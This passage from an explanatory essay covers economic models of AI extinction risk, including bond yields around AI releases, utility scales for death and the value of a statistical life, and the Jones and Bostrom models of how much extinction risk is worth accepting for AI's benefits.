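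Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was chance by comparing the release dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. They also looked separately at the 17 releases around which the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier and the 13 around which it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. That result held after correction for testing many bonds at once, in windows of both 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release. A second method, which shifts the yield data in time, confirmed it only for the shorter window.

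In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme event by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. An extreme event is either extinction or abundance so complete that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because the equation multiplies growth by γ. Multiplied by 30 releases, it implies that the annual probability fell by 2.9 percentage points, which is implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi find the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions hard to believe.

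Comparing two kinds of government bonds can test whether changing fears of extinction explain all of the price movements. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so its probability can't affect the ratio of their prices. But the ratio did change around the releases for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, although the change was only marginally significant at the shorter end of that range. Something other than the odds of extinction must have moved at least some of these prices.

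Yields could fall for several reasons when investors become more optimistic about AI. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds drops to nearly zero. Most of the new wealth can go to people who own risky assets, so those who hold safe bonds expect less future wealth and have more reason to save. Faster growth might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

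All the leading models from those four companies were closed, meaning that the developers did not publish the models' parameters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, so AI's overall effect on yields may be smaller than either group of releases suggests. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studied a slower change, the increase of about one percentage point since 2020 in estimates of the underlying US real interest rate, and found that news about AI did not explain it.

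### Inferring a low risk from low rates

A high interest rate could reflect fear of extinction or hope of riches, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. In the earlier example, a rate of 8% could result from a 5% annual risk of extinction with 2% growth, or from no risk with 7% growth. A high rate could also have a third cause. In a separate model, Maresca (2025) shows that households competing to own wealth before AI arrives could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16% without any risk of extinction.

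In the equation, low rates rule out both a high risk and fast growth, which makes them look more informative. But uncertainty about future consumption also lowers rates, because it makes people save more. In the standard formula, it lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. At γ = 2, annual growth would need a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points to offset the effect of a 5% extinction risk on rates. That is far more than rich countries normally experience, though perhaps not absurd for people who expect AI to upend the economy.

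Growth may also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. In one example that Chow and colleagues discuss, growth brings a stream of new goods that people want to buy, so extra money remains as valuable as before. Interest rates would then be a poor signal of an AI boom, but fear of extinction would still push them up.

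For the risks that most forecasters consider, the bigger problem is that the effect on interest rates is tiny. The AI experts' 3% forecast for 2100 in the 2022 tournament averages about 0.04% a year. If every investor agreed with them, interest rates would rise by 0.04 percentage points. The equation is far too inaccurate to detect that. With the values used above, it predicts a rate of 3% when there is no danger, but the US ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, which taken literally would imply an annual extinction risk of −1.4%. Low rates are reasonable evidence that investors as a group did not expect a 5% risk every year, but we can't infer from them whether investors thought the risk was 0.01% or 0.1%.

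Wealthier people's beliefs also have more effect on market prices. Suppose people who own 1% of all wealth put the annual risk of extinction at 20%, and everyone else puts it at zero. In the simplest model with γ = 1, the interest rate depends on the average belief weighted by wealth, so it would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Even this assumes that the worried minority can borrow freely against their future income. Many investors also manage other people's savings, which limits how far they can act on their own beliefs. A pension fund manager who expects extinction still has to hold bonds so that the fund can pay pensions if extinction doesn't happen.

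In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a price because they profit when they turn out to be right. Someone who knew that extinction was coming could sell thirty-year bonds short at $41 and make $31 on each if other investors became frightened enough to push the price down to $10, but would gain nothing from the trade if they never did. The trader could still spend their savings and borrow, like the pessimist in a prepaid bet, but one person's extra spending would barely move the interest rate. Even a well-founded belief in extinction might therefore have almost no effect on bond prices until many investors shared it.

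## Placing death on a utility scale

The terminal utility D cancels when a choice doesn't affect the chance of dying, as when someone buys shares during a missile scare. It doesn't cancel when someone takes a job on an oil rig or agrees to an operation, because these choices change that chance. The chooser then has to know how much worse death is than their present life, relative to how much the gamble could improve that life.

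### The zero point and the gap

Economists usually set the utility of death to zero, which Charles Jones calls "a free normalization" in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The utility of present life then measures the gap between living and dying, so it cannot also be chosen arbitrarily.

People make mistakes when they take a utility function from work on saving or investment, where the zero point makes no difference, and then assign death a utility of zero. A common choice of function is the natural logarithm of consumption, ln c, which is zero when consumption is one unit, whether that unit is a dollar, a thousand dollars or a person's current income.

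Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year can double that for life by accepting a 10% risk of immediate death. With death at zero, the decision depends on the unit:

| Unit of consumption | Utility now | Utility if doubled | Expected utility of the gamble | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 10.2 | refuse |
| $1,000 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | accept |
| $40,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.62 | accept |

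Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars subtracts 6.9 from the utility of every outcome in which the person lives, but doesn't change the utility of death. This shrinks the gap between living and dying, so the person appears to mind death less. In the bottom row, present life is no better than death, and the person would accept any risk of death short of certainty for the smallest raise.

Another common function, −1/c, is negative at every level of consumption, so if death has a utility of zero, even the best possible life would be worse than dying. Jones avoids this by adding a positive constant to the utility of being alive. The constant does not affect how much a person should save, but it largely determines which risks of death they should take.

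### The price of a risk

Let w be a person's wealth and m a payment for accepting a probability p of death. The person is indifferent when

(1 − p)·u(w + m) + p·D = u(w).

Subtracting D from both sides gives

(1 − p)·[u(w + m) − D] = u(w) − D.

The right side is the gap in utility between present life and death. The payment has to widen that gap enough to make up for the chance of losing all of it.

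For a small risk, the payment is small too, and it raises utility by about m × u′(w), where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The condition then simplifies to

m / p ≈ [u(w) − D] / u′(w).

This ratio is the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people each require $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million in total and on average one dies, so the value is $10 million. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life and Other Nonmonetary Benefits* makes the same calculation using what people would pay to remove such a risk.

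The value of a statistical life is a price per unit of small risk, so a person who sets it at $10 million may not be willing to die for $10 million. It also depends on how much utility the person gets from an extra dollar. If two people have the same gap in utility between life and death, but one is richer and gets less from an extra dollar, the richer one will name a higher price.

According to *How to value a person's life*, a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as dying. This proportion holds for risks of any size when measured in utility, but only for small risks when measured in money, because it takes a large payment to compensate for a large risk, and the later dollars add less utility than the first.

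### When no payment is enough

Suppose that utility has an upper limit ū, which a person approaches but never reaches as they get richer. Even unlimited money then raises the gap only to ū − D, so no payment can buy a risk above

1 − [u(w) − D] / (ū − D).

Jones uses a value of a statistical life of around $10 million for the United States. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the average annual consumption of $40,000. If we choose the unit of utility so that 1% more consumption adds 0.01, a year of life at present consumption has a utility of about 6 and death has a utility of 0.

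The highest acceptable risk of death depends on the shape of the utility function. With CRRA utility (constant relative risk aversion) and γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of its present level. If utility is 6 at c = 1, then ū is 7, and utility stays below 7 however high consumption rises. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of 16.7%, so this person would refuse to play however much money they were offered.

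The next table compares the full formula with the rule for small risks, which multiplies p by six years' consumption. The amounts are extra consumption per year for life.

| Risk of death | Small-risk rule | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $24 | $24 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,581 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $18,462 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $1,680,000 |
| 16.7% | $40,000 | no amount is enough |

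The rule works well up to about 1% and then fails badly. The 6 is based on evidence about how people trade money for small risks. The upper limit of 7 comes from extending an assumed curve to incomes far beyond anyone's experience. Raising it to 8 would increase the maximum acceptable risk from 14% to 25%. If utility had no upper limit, a large enough payment could make up for any risk short of certain death.

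### Howard's black and white pills

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1980 paper in which Ronald Howard of Stanford University imagined a black pill that kills painlessly with probability p, and asked how much money a person would want to take it. His example is a 25-year-old man who expects to live another 46 years and has $20,000 a year to spend beyond bare survival. The man would be about equally happy with that $20,000 or with an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life.

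The man wants $243 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of a statistical life of $2.43 million. His price rises in proportion to the risk until about 1%, then faster, and at 10.3% no sum is enough. On Howard's scale, immediate death has a utility of −1 and the upper limit is 0. The man's present prospects have a utility of about −0.103, which already allows for the chance that he will die young. The formula then gives 1 − 0.897/1, or 10.3%, so the result doesn't depend on assigning death a utility of zero.

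Howard also imagined a white pill that removes a risk the man already faces, such as that of a dangerous operation. Even to escape certain death, he can pay only what he has, which is $363,000, the price of an annuity worth his entire $20,000 a year. Howard argued that the same person can consistently refuse any finite sum to die and be able to pay only $363,000 to be saved. This was his answer to people who object to putting a price on life because nobody would sell theirs. For small risks, the amount the man would demand to accept a risk and the amount he would pay to remove it are both about $2.43 million times the probability of death.

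Howard called a one-in-a-million chance of death a *micromort* to make small risks easier to discuss. The man's price is $2.43 per micromort, and Howard considered this price valid up to about 1,000 micromorts. In 1966, motor vehicle accidents exposed the average American to about 270 micromorts. The man would pay up to $656 a year to eliminate that risk, so a safety measure that cost $1,000 would not be worth buying.

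Howard treated lasting dangers the same way. Doubling the man's risk of death at every age, which some people considered comparable to heavy smoking, would shorten his life expectancy by 7.8 years. He would want $212,000 to accept the added risk.

### Can death be infinitely bad?

All of this assumes that D is finite, which follows from the Continuity axiom. Under that axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let C be death, B present life and A present life with an extra $10. If D were minus infinity, any gamble with a chance of death would have an expected utility of minus infinity, so it could not be as good as B, however small the chance.

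Treating death as infinitely bad would also make expected utility useless for everyday decisions. Crossing a road, playing Russian roulette and staying in bed would all have an expected utility of minus infinity, because each carries some risk of death. Someone could instead rank acts by their risk of death and consider money only to break ties, but hardly anyone is willing to give up everything beyond subsistence for the slightest reduction in risk, as this ranking would require.

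The earlier example of crossing a street for a dropped $10 bill gives the axiom only weak support. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that people may not think about the danger when they cross. Even if they do, their willingness to take the risk doesn't show that refusing would be irrational.

Stefánsson has a better argument, which goes through a series of small steps. It applies to anyone who, when there is no risk, simply wants more of something that comes in small amounts, such as lifetime income. We can apply it to years of life:

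- Someone expects to live 40 more years. They would accept some small chance of living slightly less in return for a good chance of living slightly more.
- Make the bad outcome slightly worse, say another week shorter, and reduce its probability to compensate. If the reduction is large enough, the person should be indifferent to the change.
- Repeat this until the bad outcome is immediate death. Its probability is now tiny but still above zero.

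If the person is indifferent at every step, and indifference carries over from one step to the next, they must accept some risk of immediate death for a slight gain. To avoid this conclusion, they have to reject a step. Stefánsson shows that they can do so consistently by setting a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic, so that no reduction in probability makes up for crossing it. Such a threshold seems hard to defend for length of life, because it might have to fall between dying now and dying in an hour.

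He also considers a weaker axiom that allows people to risk a catastrophe only when the possible gain is large enough. Under this axiom, a person could refuse to take any risk of death for $10 but accept some risk to cure a painful disease.

### The pill experiment

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, asked people a version of Howard's question. In February 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an email asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed one of the pills and survived would receive a million francs tax-free, which the paper converts to $220,000. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused. When Chanel and Chichilnisky repeated the question in 2009, 77 of 120 refused.

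We can calculate what a refusal implies from the formula for the price of a risk. If m is not enough, then

u(w) − D > [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w + m) − u(w)].

With p at one in a billion, the gap between life and death must be about a billion times the benefit of having the money. If every dollar were as useful as the last, each person who refused would value their life at more than

$220,000 / 0.000000001 = $220 trillion.

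Chanel and Chichilnisky put the usual range in the literature at $1.7 million to $7 million. Even at $7 million, a fair price for the pill would be less than one cent. By Howard's 1966 figures, the pill is about as dangerous as two minutes of the average American's exposure to traffic accidents.

Extra dollars become less useful as people get richer, so $220 trillion is too high, but at ordinary rates this decline is far too small to explain the refusals. Spread over 40 years, $220,000 would raise consumption of $40,000 a year by about 14%. With γ = 2 and the utilities used earlier, that increase would justify accepting a 2% risk of death, about 20 million times the risk from the pill.

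Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, found an exponential utility function that can explain refusal of the pill by someone whose life is worth $7 million or less. It also gives sensible prices for small bets, valuing a coin toss that pays $100 or $200 within a few cents of its $150 average. But the function does this by making extra money almost worthless to a living person. If we set death at the utility of having nothing, someone who values their life at $7 million and is only just indifferent to the pill would not accept a two-in-a-billion risk of death for any sum, so they should refuse any payment to spend five minutes near traffic.

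### Chichilnisky's alternative

Chichilnisky concludes that expected utility theory itself is at fault. She rejects a continuity axiom used by the economist Kenneth Arrow, under which no event, however terrible, can reverse a preference if it is unlikely enough. Arrow noted that most people prefer five cents to two cents and two cents to death. The axiom implies that they should also prefer five cents with a small enough chance of death to a safe two cents, which he admitted might seem "outrageous at first blush".

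Her replacement axioms require choices to be sensitive to both rare and frequent events. They lead to a criterion with two parts:

value = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term for extreme events)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. When there are few options, the extreme term behaves much like the utility of the worst outcome.

Blasco and Chichilnisky give an example in which life is worth $3 million and utility is proportional to money. For simplicity, the $220,000 arrives even if the pill kills. The value of taking it is then

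λ × [(1 − p) × $3,000,000 + $220,000] + (1 − λ) × $220,000.

As p approaches zero, this approaches λ × $3,000,000 + $220,000. Refusing the pill is worth $3 million, so a person whose λ is below about 0.927 will refuse however small the risk is. With λ = 0.95, the person would accept a risk of up to 2.5%.

For someone with a low λ, a bigger pile of pills makes no difference, but a bigger payment does. With λ = 0.9, any payment above $300,000 would be enough if the risk were tiny. This fits the comments of several participants who said they refused because the sum was too small to change their lives.

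A serious problem with this explanation is that refusing the pill isn't safe either. Participants who refused could still have died in an accident that afternoon, which was far more likely than picking the lethal pill. If the extreme term reflects the worst possible outcome, it is the same for both options and cancels, so the choice depends only on expected utility. The criterion then explains a refusal only if the participant thinks of the pill as dangerous and ordinary life as completely safe.

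### Were the refusals mistakes?

A defender of expected utility can reply that the theory describes how people should choose, and that many of the participants chose badly. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that those who refused may have focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability. Lack of training is a poor explanation, since 84% of the 1998 participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. But even people with that training may not have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a billion and one in a thousand.

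Of the 57 people who answered in both years, 12 switched from accepting to refusing and 3 switched the other way. One of those three explained the switch by saying that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for much smaller rewards, which is the street-crossing argument.

Nine of the 15 people who changed their answer had had a child since 1998. One new parent didn't want to add any risk that could hurt the children, however tiny, though this parent presumably still travelled by car, which also carries such a risk. Having children can make death worse, but to justify refusing the money, death would have to be a billion times as bad as the money was good.

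Participants might also have doubted that only one pill was lethal. But at $7 million for a statistical life, $220,000 is roughly the price of a 3% risk, so they would have had to be very suspicious to refuse for that reason. Since nobody had to swallow a pill or turn down real money, participants lost nothing by refusing. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike the idea of selling even a minute chance of death, but weak evidence about where death lies on their utility scales.

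### Money left to heirs

Howard assumed that his subject placed no value on the estate he would leave. Many people do, and for them D rises with the amount of money their heirs receive. If the payment for taking a risk arrives whether or not the person dies, the condition for accepting becomes

(1 − p)·u(w + m) + p·D(w + m) = u(w).

For small risks, this hardly changes the price. The heirs of someone who takes $243 for a 1-in-10,000 risk have only that one chance in 10,000 of inheriting it. The maximum acceptable risk can change a great deal, because the payments are then enormous. Suppose that D approaches an upper limit D̄ as the inheritance grows. The maximum risk is

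[ū − u(w)] / (ū − D̄).

With present life at 6, the upper limit at 7 and death with the current estate at 0, the results are:

| Utility of dying and leaving unlimited money (D̄) | Highest risk money can buy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

A parent with D̄ above 1 would play Russian roulette if the payment to the family were large enough. A parent with D̄ = 6 would accept certain death in exchange for unlimited wealth for the children. Neither would accept such odds if the risk were human extinction, because no heirs would be left to receive the money, and the maximum acceptable risk would fall back to 14%.

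### Utility with no lower limit

Utility may also lack a lower limit. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this unbounded loss can overwhelm an expected utility calculation, a result known as the "dismal theorem".

It arises when the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity rises, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. In the invented example below, each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before and leaves people with a tenth as much to consume. With γ = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable.

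| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar, relative to now | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The last column grows tenfold with every row, so its sum has no limit. A dollar that is sure to survive the disaster therefore has infinite expected value, and society should give up almost everything it has today to pass on one such dollar.

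Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid, because we can't use past experience to estimate the probability of events far outside it. In 2009 he roughly estimated that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and said they weren't based on hard science.

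Capping the loss makes the sum finite, but the total depends far more on the cap than on the more likely disasters. The last column adds up to 111 if the worst disaster leaves people with a thousandth of what they consume now, and to 111,111 if it leaves them with a millionth.

Death provides an obvious floor for utility, since nobody can live on $40 a year. Weitzman set a similar floor using a generalised value of a statistical life, which represents how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. He acknowledged that the results then depend critically on this value, which he thought was presumably very big.

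A utility curve is an unreliable guide to the gap between life and death for a given individual. On the curve used earlier, 7 − 1/c, utility falls to the level of death when consumption is a seventh of its present level, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and would strongly disagree that they might as well be dead. The curve was fitted to Americans with average consumption, and it may be as inaccurate for the very poor as for the very rich.

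Even if we accept the curve, the choice of floor decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose people could remove a 1% risk of catastrophe by permanently reducing their consumption. The most they should give up is:

| Utility of the catastrophe | Loss compared with present life | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one's own death) | 6 | 6% |
| −54 | 60 | 38% |
| −594 | 600 | 86% |

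Chanel and Chichilnisky report that Weitzman (2011) later suggested thinning or cutting off the tail of the distribution, or limiting utility, and admitted that such choices are subjective. The amounts people charge to take small risks themselves give some support to the top row of the table, at least for their own deaths, but we can't infer from them how much worse the end of civilisation would be.

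## How the utility scale sets the acceptable risk of death

Suppose someone can take an all-or-nothing gamble that will either kill them at once or give them a better life. If they refuse, their life goes on as before. Let death have utility 0, which is harmless as long as the other utilities start from the same zero. Let V₀ be the utility of present life and V₁ the utility of success. With a probability p of death, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × V₁, so it beats refusing as long as p is below

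risk cutoff = 1 − V₀ / V₁.

The *risk cutoff* is the highest probability of death at which the gamble is still worth taking. It is 50% if success is twice as good as present life and 9% if success is a tenth better. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the gamble because they use different utility scales.

### One gamble on several scales

Suppose success multiplies a person's consumption by 55 for life, which for the average American would mean an increase from $40,000 to $2.2 million a year. As in the previous section, a year of present life is worth six times what the person consumes in it, so V₀ is 6. With CRRA utility, V₁ depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value:

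- With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), V₁ = 6 + ln 55 = 10.0, and the risk cutoff is 40%.
- With γ = 2, V₁ = 7 − 1/55 = 6.98, and the cutoff is 14%.
- With γ = 3, V₁ = 6.5 − 1/(2 × 55²) = 6.50, and the cutoff is 8%.

The same calculation for other gains gives:

| Consumption multiplies by | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
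| 55 | 40% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| no limit | any risk short of certain death | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The utility scales give similar acceptable risks for a doubling of consumption, which many people experience during their lives, but very different ones for gains that hardly anyone has experienced. At γ = 3, a doubling provides most of the benefit that money can bring, so the person would accept very little more risk for unlimited wealth than for a doubling.

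### Jones's stopping point

The 55-fold rise comes from a model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the journal version of a 2023 working paper by the economist Charles Jones. He asks when society should stop using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance per year of causing extinction. Society chooses only how many years to run it. All the growth and risk from those years then arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount each year forever.

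Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says he made up the risk figure. Population size and the discount rate multiply the value of every option equally, so neither affects the choice.

Another year of running the AI raises consumption by a fraction g and adds a probability δ of losing everything. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the extra year is worth the risk as long as δ × v is less than g. Society should therefore stop when

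v = g / δ.

Here g/δ is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The value of life, v, starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 only after a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, so v reaches 10 after consumption increases by 57%.

| Utility | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
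|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The 33% is lower than the 40% cutoff for the same increase in consumption because the two numbers answer different questions. The cutoff is the risk at which the whole gamble is no better than refusing, while Jones's figure is the total risk at the point where one more year stops being worth it. The expected utility of running the AI for different periods, with logarithmic utility, shows the difference:

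| Years of use | Total risk of extinction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 20 | 18% | 6.55 |
| 40 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 60 | 45% | 6.59 |
| 80 | 55% | 6.29 |
| 95 | 61% | 5.99 |

Society does best by stopping after 40 years, which leaves it clearly better off than never starting. It would be almost indifferent between continuing for 95 years and never starting.

Doubling the annual risk to 2% halves g/δ to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society should never switch the AI on. This is true for every γ, because γ affects only how v changes as people get richer. The AI stops being worth using at all once the annual risk reaches 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore reduces the best period of use from 40 years to none. Nobody knows the annual risk that precisely, so we can't determine from the model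 whether to use such an AI.

The acceptable risk also varies with income. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% to get the AI started, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8%. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that poorer countries might be more willing than rich ones to take the risk. He also warned that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

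### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI or refuse it forever. Extinction, if it happens, comes at the moment of adoption. A society that refuses still grows by 2% a year, and 1% of its people die each year. The model discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. Jones calculates these risk cutoffs:

| | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
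|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk of death in exchange for unlimited consumption is about 7%, half the 14% in the earlier table. It is lower because people who refuse AI still get richer through ordinary growth, which gradually gives them half the utility that unlimited wealth would have added.

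Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility (γ = 1) justifies accepting any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for unlimited consumption, and he notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. Rejecting a utility function because it leads to absurd choices is reasonable. But if we choose γ partly because it implies caution about extinction, we can't then cite the model as independent support for caution.

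Longer lives raise the cutoff much more than extra wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Without AI, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year, so a constant level of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times one year of it. With the lower death rate, it is worth 1/0.015 = 67 times one year. Even if consumption were the same with and without AI, the cutoff would be 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since extra years of life don't lose their value in his model as extra dollars do.

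Caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which makes the distant future count for much more. For unlimited consumption at γ = 2, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. These cutoffs are for a social planner who counts people not yet born. Because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. He gets a similar result with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that case, a planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

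The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* tests how the cutoff changes with the way the planner values population size. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and brings unlimited consumption, the cutoff is 52% when every additional person counts equally. It falls to 36% if the planner uses the logarithm of the population and to 8% with a more strongly curved function. The 36% is unreliable because the post sets today's population to 1, on the grounds that shifting a utility scale makes no difference. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population is worth no more than extinction. This is the same mistake as measuring consumption in units of $40,000 and leaving death at zero. If the planner measured population in individual people instead, faster growth would add far less relative to the value of today's population, and the cutoff would be much lower.

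### Counting years instead of money

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. He measures the outcomes by life expectancy rather than money. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

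With V₀ = 40 and V₁ = 1,400, the same formula gives a cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% depends on counting a year in the distant future as fully as next year. Bostrom later introduces a discount rate for people who simply care less about what happens further in the future. If a person's annual risk of death is m and their discount rate is ρ, their remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. With 40 years left, m is 2.5%. His assumptions then imply these cutoffs for a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it:

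| Discount rate | Present life, in discounted years | Life after success, in discounted years | Risk cutoff | Cutoff if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |

At a 3% discount rate, even immortality would raise the cutoff only from 44% to 45%. Discounting limits the value of extra years much as a γ above 1 limits the value of extra money.

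Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of discounted years to an exponent of 0.74, citing health economics research that found exponents between about 0.65 and 0.85. Applying 0.74 to the now-or-never choice lowers the cutoff from 97% to 93% without discounting, and from 44% to 35% with a 3% discount rate. The discount rate therefore affects the cutoff much more than this exponent does.

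### Waiting for a safer attempt

People who think the risk is too high today can wait for it to fall, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the remaining risk by a constant percentage each year. Let r be the continuous rate of that reduction, m₀ the annual death rate now and m₁ the death rate after success. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

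(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The formula says to launch when it reaches 19%, which takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start will have died by then. The waits for other starting points are:

| Risk at the start | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
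| 5% | launch now | launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and is soon unnecessary if research is very fast.

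Discounting at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years because the centuries after success count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if that life were infinitely good, the wait would still be 3.6 years. Almost everything would then depend on reaching that life, and for the first 3.6 years safety research raises the chance of a successful launch faster than deaths and discounting reduce the value of success.

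Bostrom finds that when people value extra years less, the best waits are longer and the risk they should accept at launch is slightly lower.

He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a working system, and then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that stage. Sometimes it is also worth hurrying to reach that stage. If safety tests are available, launching early when the system passes and waiting when it fails is better than fixing a launch date.

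These results depend on death rates staying high while people wait for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a coming treatment that slows age-related decline by 90%. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than die in ten years at today's rates. If treatments had already raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the now-or-never cutoff at a 3% discount rate would be 23% instead of 44%.

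### Priority to people who are worse off

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of death is 87% for someone with five years left and 34% for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Under these theories, the best launch date is earlier, because the people who get extra weight have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that this holds for poor countries despite their younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average.

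The conclusion changes on what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. A 30-year-old who already expects to reach 70 would gain almost nothing from living for centuries, so the highest risk of death they should accept would be close to zero unless their quality of life also improved. If life became twice as good, the cutoff would be 50%.

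Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the poor health that usually accompanies it. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in bad health, but much weaker evidence of how they would value their 500th year.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

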